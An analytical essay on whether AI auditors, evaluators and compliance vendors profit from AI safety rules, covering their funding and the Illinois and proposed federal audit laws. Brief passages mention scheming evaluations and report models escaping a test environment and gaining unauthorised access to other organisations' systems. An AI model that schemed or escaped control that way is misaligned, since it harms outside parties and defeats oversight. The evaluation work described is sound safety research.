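# AI auditors, evaluators and compliance vendors as commercial beneficiaries of AI safety rules

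## The bootleggers and Baptists theory and how to apply it to auditors

AI assurance is the work of testing, auditing, certifying or documenting artificial intelligence systems so that other people can rely on them. It was largely a research topic for most of a decade, until legislators began to make parts of it compulsory. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, trace this change through two laws on online platforms, the European Union's Digital Services Act and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. They also list audit duties or proposals in the United States, Canada and Australia. An audit mandate is a legal duty on a company to let an outside party examine its AI system or its safety practices, and each mandate creates customers for those who sell audits. The sellers range from established accounting and law firms to new entrants,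 and Oxford Law Blogs (2026) calls them "AI-gatekeepers".

In the economic theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", a bootlegger is a business that profits from a regulation and therefore supports it, openly or quietly. A Baptist is a group that supports the same regulation on moral or public-interest grounds. Writers who apply the theory to AI usually identify the large developers as the bootleggers. Firms that test AI systems or sell compliance paperwork may fit the role better, but that depends on evidence about their income and conduct.

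An audit here means checking a company's claims or practices against a stated standard or law. That requires agreement on what the auditor examines and what the pass mark is. For AI systems that agreement is often missing, and it may be unclear whether a system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81% (Tech Policy Press). An evaluation measures what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards hold up, and it can be useful without a pass mark. Red-teaming means attacking a system or trying to make it misbehave, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into giving instructions it ought to refuse. One firm may sell all of these services. Other vendors do no testing and instead sell governance software, which keeps an inventory of a company's AI systems and produces the records that rules or customers require. Terzis and colleagues complain that people use "compliance" and "auditing" almost interchangeably.

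### Stigler, Yandle and the demand for regulation

The older half of the theory comes from George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", whereas the common view at the time was that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Whoever can direct the state's power to coerce can profit from it. An industry may want four things from the state: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that help or hinder related products, and help with fixing prices.

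Stigler explains why industries rarely choose cash, even though it sounds like the best of these. American oil refiners had obtained import quotas that cost the country $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, when about $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, while a quota kept the gain among existing firms. Voters put up with such arrangements because each loses too little to make it worth learning about the policy and fighting it. The industry has a great deal at stake, so it brings votes and money to the political parties.

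Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but his general claim was very strong. A ProMarket assessment fifty years later lists five core weaknesses in the article, the first being that Stigler "overclaims". The economist Sam Peltzman kept the insight but softened it, arguing that a rule can benefit health or safety on balance and still favour large firms over small ones (Conversable Economist, 2022). For example, drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and the cost of doing so weighs more heavily on a small innovator.

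Bruce Yandle reached a similar conclusion while working in government. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a White House body, to review proposed federal rules. He was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared that the council's economists would succeed in removing them. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained this using the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to close one day a week. Regulators are content too, since the laws are easy to administer.

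Yandle said at the time that the theory was "not new", but it adds to Stigler's theory an explanation of how a private interest gets its way in public. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle wrote that "it takes both" money and moral argument. Money alone rarely gets a rule through a legislature because politicians need a reason they can give voters, and moral argument alone often lacks the resources.

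The later article also draws attention to the wording of rules. Bootleggers want a ban on Sunday *sales*, but a ban on Sunday *drinking* would ruin their trade, even though it might please the Baptists just as well. Yandle's main case from environmental law is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment for cleaning exhaust gas, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. A limit on emissions would have let plants comply by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. The scrubber requirement removed western coal's advantage, and interest groups tied to high-sulphur eastern coal celebrated along with most environmental groups.

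Bootleggers and Baptists can end up behind the same rule without conspiring. Yandle and the economist Adam Smith (a modern namesake) later described four ways this can happen, which the John Locke Foundation (2015) summarises: the bootlegger borrows the Baptists' language, the two groups pursue the same goal without any contact, the bootlegger gives the Baptists support, or the government organises both into a coalition. Boudreaux and Meiners (2020), in *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle*, call the combination "often unintentional". The theory also doesn't assume that anyone is insincere. The R Street Institute, a think tank that applies the theory to AI, writes that such alliances "need not be cynical", because people in an industry may share the advocates' worries. Nor does the term "bootlegger" imply lawbreaking here. The Center for Growth and Opportunity applies it to anyone who takes political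 action for narrow economic gain.

A rule is also not necessarily bad because somebody profits from it. Whether Sunday closing reduces drunkenness does not depend on how much the bootlegger earns. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which applies Stigler's argument to AI, likewise says that the tendency of industries to capture their regulators does not make all regulation "futile or malign". This caveat deserves some weight because much of the writing on bootleggers and Baptists comes from institutions that favour free markets, and they mostly pick examples in which the rule misfired.

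### How the theory reached AI

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), brought the theory into the AI debate in June 2023 with *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He cast people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity as the Baptists. The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from competition by start-ups and open-source software. As a precedent, he cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to rein in the big banks. Andreessen says those banks grew much larger afterwards.

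The accusation was aimed at a type of company, and there was little evidence about particular companies. Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate* that when Andreessen repeated the accusation on a podcast in July, a spokesperson for a16z declined to say which "big companies" he meant. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told lawmakers in May that he did not want to slow down smaller start-ups or open-source efforts, according to Fortune (2023). Andreessen was not a neutral observer, since his firm invests in start-ups and he sat on the board of Meta.

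A second accusation in the essay comes closer to the assurance industry. Andreessen wrote that some apparent Baptists are also bootleggers, because a "whole profession" of AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers earns its living from alarm. The critic Alan Jacobs, in published notes on the essay, objected that one of the links offered as proof leads to a project by researchers already employed at Stanford, who found many benefits in AI as well as causes for concern. More generally, if any salary makes a person a bootlegger, hardly any Baptists remain and the distinction is no longer useful. The test should be whether the salary depends on the rule. A university pays its ethicists whether or not a legislature passes an audit law, but a firm founded to perform compulsory audits may have little to sell without one.

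Andreessen came close to naming such firms. In Confino's account, the barrier that big companies want consists of "fleets of lawyers", policy staff and "compliance checklists", but Andreessen did not name the firms that sell the checklists. Two years later, his a16z colleague McCune (2025) extended the charge to advocacy groups and their funders in *The Precautionary Empire* and complained of "impossible audit demands" in state bills. But the opportunists were again companies guarding their market share against start-ups.

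A developer pays for compliance and comes out ahead only if the rule hurts its rivals more, whereas an auditor earns revenue from that compliance. In Stigler's scheme the auditor sells a complement, a product people buy along with another, as they buy butter with bread, and a mandate obliges the developer or its customers to buy both. Tyre-pressure monitors are a similar case. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader pressed for them decades before any law required them, and a voluntary market grew up in the meantime. The TREAD Act of 2000 then led to a federal requirement that made them standard equipment. Boudreaux and Meiners count the monitors' makers among the bootleggers, since they stood to sell far more under a mandate.

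The public-interest case for auditing AI includes the growth of an auditing industry among its aims. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) argues for government-mandated audits by professional auditors who follow established standards under government oversight, and expects an emerging industry of AI auditors to help hold AI systems to account. *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026* (Rieben, 2026), a post on an IT assurance firm's blog, says that Illinois has become the first American state to require independent audits of AI safety measures, starting in 2028. It compares the moment to the early years of cloud computing, when adoption of the services far outpaced anyone's ability to verify them. The post is ordinary marketing. It shows that the firm sees business in the law, but it isn't evidence of how the law came to pass.

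Opponents of state regulation can end up supporting the same market. The R Street Institute warns that large AI developers could capture regulators and recommends private governance instead, including for-profit providers that write and enforce rules for AI companies. It expects competition to discipline these providers, because one whose assurances proved worthless would lose credibility and customers. That may be right, but such a provider would still have a commercial interest in what the law requires people to buy.

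Stigler's article also gives a reason to doubt that auditors would gain much by lobbying. Part of it examines how occupations obtain licensing laws, which keep out unlicensed competitors. An occupation that serves the general public meets little organised resistance, since the cost to each customer is small. A small occupation that sells only to a few large employers should find licensing much harder to obtain, because those employers have the means and the motive to fight it. Veterinarians, whose main customers were livestock farmers, obtained licensing later in the states where livestock was most important. Stigler admitted that the statistical results were "not robust". Still, the firms that test the most advanced AI models sell to a handful of very rich companies, and on this reasoning they should succeed only where those companies acquiesce or the public case is strong enough to overcome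 their opposition.

### A four-part test

Four questions, drawn from Stigler's and Yandle's arguments, can be used to check the theory against evidence. They are not a standard test and have no agreed scores or cut-offs.

1. **Income.** Does the firm's income depend on the rule? A firm with plenty of voluntary customers depends on it less than one that exists to serve the mandate.
2. **Action.** Did the firm act to obtain the rule, by lobbying, answering a consultation, drafting text or paying others to campaign?
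3. **Public case.** Did groups with a public-interest purpose supply the argument that politicians used?
4. **Shape.** Do the details of the rule favour the firm beyond what its safety purpose needs, as the scrubber requirement favoured eastern coal?

Arkansas provides an almost literal example of the theory. Some counties there are "dry", meaning that alcohol sales are banned, and residents can petition for a vote to change this. A liquor store just across the county line benefits if the county stays dry, because the county's drinkers are its customers. *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, a study based on the campaigns' compulsory disclosure reports, finds that existing liquor stores provide most of the money for keeping counties dry. According to the Cato Institute, much of the effort goes into legal challenges to petition signatures. Churches make the public case. In Sharp County in 2008,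 one committee against legalisation raised a little over $18,000, about $17,000 of it directly from churches, while a second raised much more.

It is harder to judge whether the stores shaped the rule. A ban on sales inside the county suits them better than a restriction on drinking would, because residents can still drive over the line to buy alcohol. But the stores in these campaigns were defending an existing ban, and showing that they kept a favourable rule in place is a weaker finding than showing that they wrote it.

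A firm that earns income from a rule is a beneficiary, but calling it a bootlegger requires evidence that it sought the benefit. In the early 1990s the protection of the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal timberland in the Pacific Northwest to loggers, and lumber prices rose sharply. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with the rules, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year before. Yandle counts this as a success for bootleggers and Baptists but describes no lobbying by the company for the restrictions. Weyerhaeuser did employ biologists to look for owl habitat on land other than its own, so its gain was not entirely luck. On that evidence it was a large beneficiary that may have helped apply the rule once it existed.

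Auditors will often be just as hard to classify, for practical reasons. Lobbying registers and consultation responses record open support, but a firm that funds an advocacy group or lends an expert to a drafting committee may leave little trace. Analysts also have to judge motive by conduct. An evaluator whose staff sincerely fear dangerous AI and an evaluator that wants the contracts may file the same letter in favour of the same bill, and both would meet the conditions on income and action. In such cases, it is more informative to examine whether the rule requires checks that the stated danger does not call for, or reserves the work for a kind of firm that has no special skill at it.

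## Who sells AI testing and compliance, and who pays them

Income is the easiest part of the four-part test to check, because there are records such as tax filings, funding announcements and price lists. The businesses that sell AI assurance vary widely. One of the best-known evaluators runs on donations, the large accounting firms have added AI to the services they already sold, and many start-ups run on venture capital while they look for customers. Only a few kinds of seller would lose most of their AI work if a particular law disappeared.

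### The size of the market

The most widely quoted official count comes from the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which puts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees and a gross value added of roughly £1.01 billion in 2024. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus what they buy from others, so it is smaller than revenue. The average company has about 24 employees and a gross value added of about £1.9 million.

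The figures are estimates from an economic analysis by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not totals of actual audit sales, and they use a wide definition. The government says that third-party firms, which could serve as outside examiners, make up a relatively small part of the market. It also gives an estimate of 161 "UK-based" assurance firms, from the department's first market study in November 2024, but does not explain how that number relates to the 524. The same study classed 84 companies as specialists, about one in six of the 524. Most of the others sell AI assurance alongside consulting, software or AI products of their own.

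The government expects the market to reach £18.8 billion by 2035 "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". That would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. The forecast appears in the minister's foreword to a plan for expanding the industry, so it warrants as much caution as a vendor's sales projection.

The British government estimated that the sector was already worth a billion pounds in 2024, when Britain had no general law requiring companies to have their AI systems audited. Some of the demand probably came from foreign laws and from regulators of particular industries such as finance. Even so, the sector's size suggests that AI safety rules are not its main source of income.

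The roadmap also describes weaknesses in the industry. Customers can't easily tell good providers from bad ones, and providers struggle to find staff who understand machine learning, law and auditing. Companies being examined often withhold information, either to protect trade secrets or because nobody has told them what an examiner needs. The government considered accrediting assurance firms or certifying their procedures, but judged the market too immature for either to work fully. It chose to start by building a profession, and asked a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a list of required skills.

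The UK government is also putting public money into the sector through an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, due to open in spring 2026. The fund will pay for new ways to assess the risks of highly capable AI, because the government considers market incentives to invest in new methods weak. By that reasoning, commercial demand supports routine checks more than research into the dangers that most concern supporters of AI safety laws.

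### Evaluators between charity and business

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It publishes research and carries out assessments with the developers' cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside those companies could "go rogue".

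METR does not charge AI developers for testing their models. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of the group's tax filings, shows 2024 revenue of $13.6 million, of which 99.7% came from contributions and the rest from investment income. It shows no revenue from "program services", the category that would include client fees. Expenses were $8.2 million.

METR's named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK government's AI Security Institute also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. That contract, which a public authority pays for, is the closest thing in METR's accounts to income from regulation.

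METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies. According to its *Why donate?*, it also cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

The developers still contribute in kind. They give METR access to their models and what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the models, which it uses for engineering and research as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew this help, METR would lose no cash, but some of its work could become impossible. Refusing the companies' money also makes hiring somewhat harder. Barnes wrote that fundraising limits recruitment to some degree, because AI companies offer such high pay. According to the tax data,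 METR's best-paid staff earned around $250,000 in 2024.

Judged by its income, METR is about as far from a bootlegger as an evaluator can be. Its donors give because they worry about AI, so its budget depends on that worry but not on a law requiring anyone to buy an evaluation.

Apollo Research, based in London, is known for testing whether models "scheme", meaning that they pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. In January 2026, it announced that it was leaving the charity that had hosted it to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It said that demand for its evaluations and research was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a non-profit.

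The venture firm 50Y led the new company's seed round, and the announcement lists nine other backers but not the amount. Apollo is building software that monitors AI coding agents. It plans to sell the software first to companies at the forefront of developing or using such agents, and later to a broader market. Philanthropy will continue to pay for part of its governance work and research. To protect its original purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher. Apollo will add a second such seat if the board grows to six.

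Apollo wrote that it expects AI safety to become a large market and that "we actively intend to build out and shape this market". Its investors now gain if more companies have to buy what it sells, whereas METR has no shareholders. The statement is not evidence of lobbying, because a company can shape a market by making a better product, and the demand Apollo describes came from developers before any law required them to hire it.

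Other evaluators combine grants with commissions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, lists model evaluations for the developer xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. It also lists work for the British government, the venture firm Sequoia and METR. Epoch says it does not lobby or take positions on AI policy. Accepting commissions from a developer therefore does not show that a group also campaigns for rules.

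### Security firms and the companies that buy them

Irregular, a commercial red-teaming firm formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks and how well their defences hold. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding led by the venture firms Sequoia and Redpoint. That is almost ten times what METR spent in 2024, although investors expect the money to last for years and earn a return.

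Companies have reasons to pay for AI testing whether or not a regulator requires it. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, cites two recent disclosures: Anthropic found that some of its models had escaped from a testing environment and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and OpenAI said its models were behind a cyber incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A business that connects an AI agent to its customer records can lose money from an attack in any jurisdiction, and the cost of prevention fits easily into an existing security budget.

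Established security companies have been buying start-ups that sell various mixtures of AI testing tools and software that blocks attacks on AI systems as they happen. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, SentinelOne agreed to buy Prompt Security, and F5 announced a $180 million deal for CalypsoAI. The AI developer OpenAI also announced in March 2026 that it would acquire Promptfoo, which makes software that companies use to red-team their own AI applications.

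The deals suggest that this part of the industry depends little on AI safety mandates. Security companies already sell to most large businesses and can add AI testing to the products those customers buy, so they did not need a law to find customers. An expected law may have somewhat raised the prices they paid in the deals.

A security company that finds a weakness may also sell the product that fixes it, which gives it a reason to look for problems but also to favour those its product can solve. Ownership by an AI developer limits a testing company's independence further. OpenAI can use Promptfoo's tools to test its own models, but that would be an internal check, and rival developers may hesitate to show unreleased systems to a competitor's subsidiary. Each such acquisition removes a possible outside examiner, so the specialists that remain independent could charge more if legislators later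 require outside examination of frontier models.

### Bias auditors and governance software

Firms that audit algorithms for bias are more closely tied to legal requirements. BABL AI, a small company in Iowa, audits automated hiring tools, among other systems. A typical hiring-tool audit compares how often the software selects men and women, or different racial groups, and produces a report that the client can publish. The employer or the company that makes the tool pays. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a rule that requires employers that use these tools to get an independent bias audit every year, and the rule creates much of the demand for these audits.

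Few of these firms rely on a single product. BABL AI also trains auditors. Eticas, which began in Barcelona, has examined systems from the outside without the operator's cooperation, work that the operator has no reason to pay for. Holistic AI in London sells software for managing AI risks as well as audits. This variety gives the firms some protection if a law changes or companies ignore it. It also makes it hard to measure how much they depend on regulation, since private companies rarely publish a breakdown of their sales.

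Credo AI, an American company, sells its clients subscriptions to governance software. The software matches each of a client's AI systems to the relevant laws and standards and records what the client has done to comply with them. Credo AI raised $21 million in 2024, which brought its total funding to about $41 million.

Vendors cite the law heavily when marketing this software, because a legal deadline gives customers a good reason to sign. But the records it keeps also help a company answer questionnaires from its own customers and find out which AI tools its staff are using. Each new legal requirement means more hours for an auditor, but a software vendor can add one template and sell it to every client. Governance vendors may therefore benefit from laws that differ between states and countries, even when none of them requires an outside examination.

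### Accountants and certifiers

AI assurance is a sideline for the large accounting firms, which have very good access to customers. KPMG launched a set of AI assurance services in September 2025. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, they include testing models for accuracy and regulatory compliance, checking whether changes to AI systems affect a client's financial reporting, and giving formal opinions on whether AI systems meet existing security standards. Much of this extends work that KPMG's auditors and technology consultants already did.

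The firms' sales pages differ on where demand will come from. EY predicts that regulatory oversight and public expectations "will drive demand" for AI assurance. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* is aimed at companies preparing to sell AI products to large businesses, whose buyers want evidence about risk. Both pages exist to win clients, so neither is good evidence of the market's size, but they do show that sellers can argue for the service whether or not a law requires it.

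Sales may still be modest. In Lexpert's *Accountants can help allay privacy, bias, misuse issues arising from AI*, a representative of CPA Canada, the country's professional body for accountants, reports growing demand "from major players" but also says that many accounting firms are "still exploring AI assurance as a service". CPA Canada predicts that these firms will soon be delivering the service, but it also represents them.

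Certifiers sell a more standardised product. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, including who is responsible for risks and how staff record decisions. Accredited certification bodies inspect organisations and certify those that meet the standard. Schellman, an American compliance firm, says it was the first body that ANAB, a national accreditation board, approved for this work. Accounting firms are also entering the market. Aprio gained accreditation in July 2026, according to *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026).

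One of the few published prices comes from CertPro, a seller. Its *ISO 42001 Certification Cost* says most small and medium-sized organisations spend between $15,000 and $60,000 on their first certificate. The total depends on the organisation's size, how well it already manages AI and whether it hires a consultant to prepare, so the certifier may receive only part of it.

A certificate of this kind is weak evidence of how a particular AI model behaves, because the ISO 42001 standard examines management and not the product. Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells a competing certificate, makes the same criticism. It says ISO 42001 does not measure whether an agent's safeguards work or how badly the agent fails when they don't.

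The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, sells audits of AI systems. The UK government describes the service as an independent check on a system's algorithms, models and datasets, using an international standard to measure bias. Customers buy it voluntarily. BSI's Dutch subsidiary is also a notified body, a private organisation that an EU member state designates to certify products under EU law. It assesses medical devices, some of which contain AI. Manufacturers pay for these assessments because the law requires them. A notified body's AI work therefore depends on law more than the work of any other seller described here, even if AI accounts for a small share of what it certifies.

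### A certificate that no law requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has tried to build an assurance business around customers and insurers. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding led by the investor Nat Friedman, Fortune (2025) reported. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, systems that can take actions such as issuing a refund or editing a file. Certification involves technical testing of the agent and a review of documents.

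A software company that wants to sell such an agent pays for the certificate, hoping to reassure buyers. AIUC also offers AI companies insurance to protect their business customers if an agent causes a loss. AIUC says the policies cover up to $50 million in losses and are backed by outside insurers, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. In principle, this gives insurers a financial reason to care about the quality of the test, since an insurer that trusts a worthless certificate will pay more claims. The strength of AIUC's own incentive depends on how much of the loss it would bear.

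AIUC owns the standard, approves the auditors and sells the insurance, roles that other certification systems divide among separate bodies. When Schellman became the first approved auditor, it announced that it would gather the audit evidence while AIUC would test the agent and issue the certificate. For ISO 42001, by contrast, an international organisation publishes the standard, accreditation bodies approve the certifiers, and the certifiers decide who passes.

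In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) entered the AI assurance business. It already governs SOC 2, a type of report in which an accountant examines how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data. American software companies commonly obtain one because corporate buyers ask for it before signing a contract. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), a guide for accountants, describes the new product as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that AICPA and AIUC call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

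That description comes from the sellers. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the combined product is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027. The partnership shows that the accountants expect customers, but not that they already have many.

AIUC-1 on its own has buyers. KPMG obtained a certificate for one of its own AI agents and lists Cursor, Harvey, Fin and Lovable among the other certified companies. These companies sell AI products to other businesses, and a certificate helps them through a customer's purchasing process. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that keeps a public registry of technology providers and their security credentials, agreed to let listed companies display an AIUC-1 mark, so buyers can look for it alongside other credentials. If enough buyers insist on the mark, it may become nearly compulsory for sellers even though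 no law requires it.

Some firms and people have more than one role in this market. KPMG is a certified customer and is also joining the consortium of security executives that helps develop AIUC-1. AIUC says the certification could lead to a "broader assurance relationship". Rajiv Dattani, one of AIUC's founders, was METR's chief operating officer and treasurer in 2024, according to METR's tax data. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic, and the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann is one of its investors. None of these connections shows wrongdoing, but they make it harder to treat developers and assurance firms as entirely separate beneficiaries, since Mann's investment gives him a personal stake in a company that certifies AI products.

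### How much of the income depends on law

Sellers rarely separate their revenue from compulsory and voluntary work, so any ranking involves judgement. The estimates below cover only income from AI assurance, because a large accounting firm would survive the repeal of every AI law even though some of its services would not.

| Type of seller | Who pays | Dependence on AI-related law | Main reason |
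|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators | Donors, some public bodies | Very low | They have few or no paying clients under a mandate |
| For-profit frontier evaluators | Developers, investors, some donors | Low, could rise | Developers commissioned tests before laws required them |
| Red-teaming and security firms | Developers and business users of AI | Low | Clients want to prevent attacks and losses |
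| Bias auditors | Employers and software makers | High for hiring audits, mixed elsewhere | A legal duty creates much of the demand for hiring audits |
| Governance-software vendors | Companies that use or sell AI | Medium | The same records serve regulators and customers |
| Accountants and consultancies | Existing corporate clients | Low to medium | Buyers' demands matter now, and firms expect regulation to add work |
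| Voluntary certifiers | Companies that seek a certificate | Low to medium | Certificates help with sales and may help with compliance |
| Notified bodies | Product manufacturers | Very high | The law requires their approval for certain products |
| Insurance-linked certifiers | Companies that sell AI agents | Very low | Corporate buyers and insurers create the demand |

A seller with a low rating could still gain a lot from a new mandate, as the case of tyre-pressure monitors showed. A security firm with a hundred clients could profit handsomely from a rule that required a thousand companies to buy red-teaming. But its present income is enough to sustain it without the rule, so it has less reason to spend heavily on obtaining one than a firm whose main product is a compulsory audit.

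The sellers would also want different laws from one another. Requiring companies to obtain technical tests of frontier models would help Apollo and Irregular but would bring little work to a firm that mainly certifies management systems. Accepting ISO 42001 as proof of compliance would help Schellman and Aprio, but could hurt AIUC if companies then saw no need for a private certificate as well. Governance vendors could benefit from documentation rules that require no outside auditor. METR would earn nothing from any of these rules unless it began to charge for its work, and a paid market could draw staff away from METR, which already struggles to recruit.

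## How a legal duty to be tested turns into paid work

The wording of a law determines which of these sellers earn money from it. An outside examiner gets paid only if five conditions are met. The law has to cover companies that can afford the work, specify what must be examined, and set how often. It also has to require an outsider, because otherwise a company's own staff can do the job. And some authority needs the power to punish companies that skip the examination. If any of these conditions is missing, companies may still spend heavily on compliance, but more of the money goes to their own employees, law firms and software vendors.

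### Illinois: a yearly audit for a handful of developers

The Illinois audit requirement comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

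The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act names no companies. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* mentions OpenAI and Anthropic. Airia, which sells governance software, adds Google in its post *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026).

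From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages the risk of a catastrophe. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous and the security of its weights (the numbers that training produces). Developers must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

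The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these duties. The audit report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
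- the auditor's procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have
- the methods the auditor used and the kind of information it reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The annual audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Because the framework duty starts on the same date, the first auditors will have little history to examine and may not receive most of the first year's fees until well into 2028.

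An auditor could finish this work without running a single test on a model. If a developer has committed in its framework to an outside test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, the auditor checks that the test took place. Without such a commitment, the auditor may have nothing to check. The Act does encourage the use of outside evaluators through disclosure rules. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and large developers must summarise in the report on each new model how far outside evaluators took part. But a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

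Evaluators may earn more from the Act as subcontractors. An auditor needs experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm with no such experts on staff could win the audit and hire a specialist like Apollo or Irregular for the technical part.

Only the attorney general can sue a developer over a missing audit. The state's emergency management agency can also impose penalties, but only over the disclosure statements and fees that developers owe it. The maximum penalty for a missing audit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. If an audit cost several million dollars, a developer could in theory save money by skipping it. The omission would be visible to the state and the public, though, because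 the Act also requires developers to publish the results.

Other businesses will probably earn money from the Act before any auditor does. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers start building compliance programmes and consider a trial audit before the duty begins. They are lawyers at Skadden, which advises companies on such programmes, and the memo carries a notice that it counts as advertising. Even so, a trial audit in 2027 would be extra paid work for whoever carried it out. Developers must also pay the state a share of the cost of administering the Act, which raises their costs without increasing any seller's income.

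### Two versions of a federal audit

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more demanding plan, a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It uses the same thresholds of computing power and revenue for its audits. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names four developers that would need audits: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

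The draft would require each large developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) twice a year. An IVO is a private body that a government approves to check AI systems against public standards. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs.

An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has kept its promises, but an IVO would also have to judge whether those promises were good enough. Under the draft, a model would pass if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each, but the draft doesn't say how to work this out. Applicants for a licence would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Center's director would decide whether they were adequate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations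 that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

The IVO's work would also continue between audits. If it learned that an earlier finding no longer held, perhaps because a model had gained a new ability, it would have seven days to file a further report. It would then give a signed opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate. The director could also order additional audits, for example after a safety incident. This work looks more like a permanent retainer than an annual visit, so an IVO could charge ongoing fees for it.

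The House draft sets much heavier penalties than Illinois does. The maximum is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that went six months without an IVO could owe about $180 million. The draft also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. *A view from DC*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls this a liability shield. The protection would make IVOs' work less risky and probably cheaper to insure.

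But the compulsory market might not last long. The duty to publish a framework and the Center that issues the licences would both expire three years after the law took effect unless Congress renewed them. The first audit could come as late as the end of the first year, so a firm that spent heavily on becoming an IVO might have only about two years of assured work to recover the cost.

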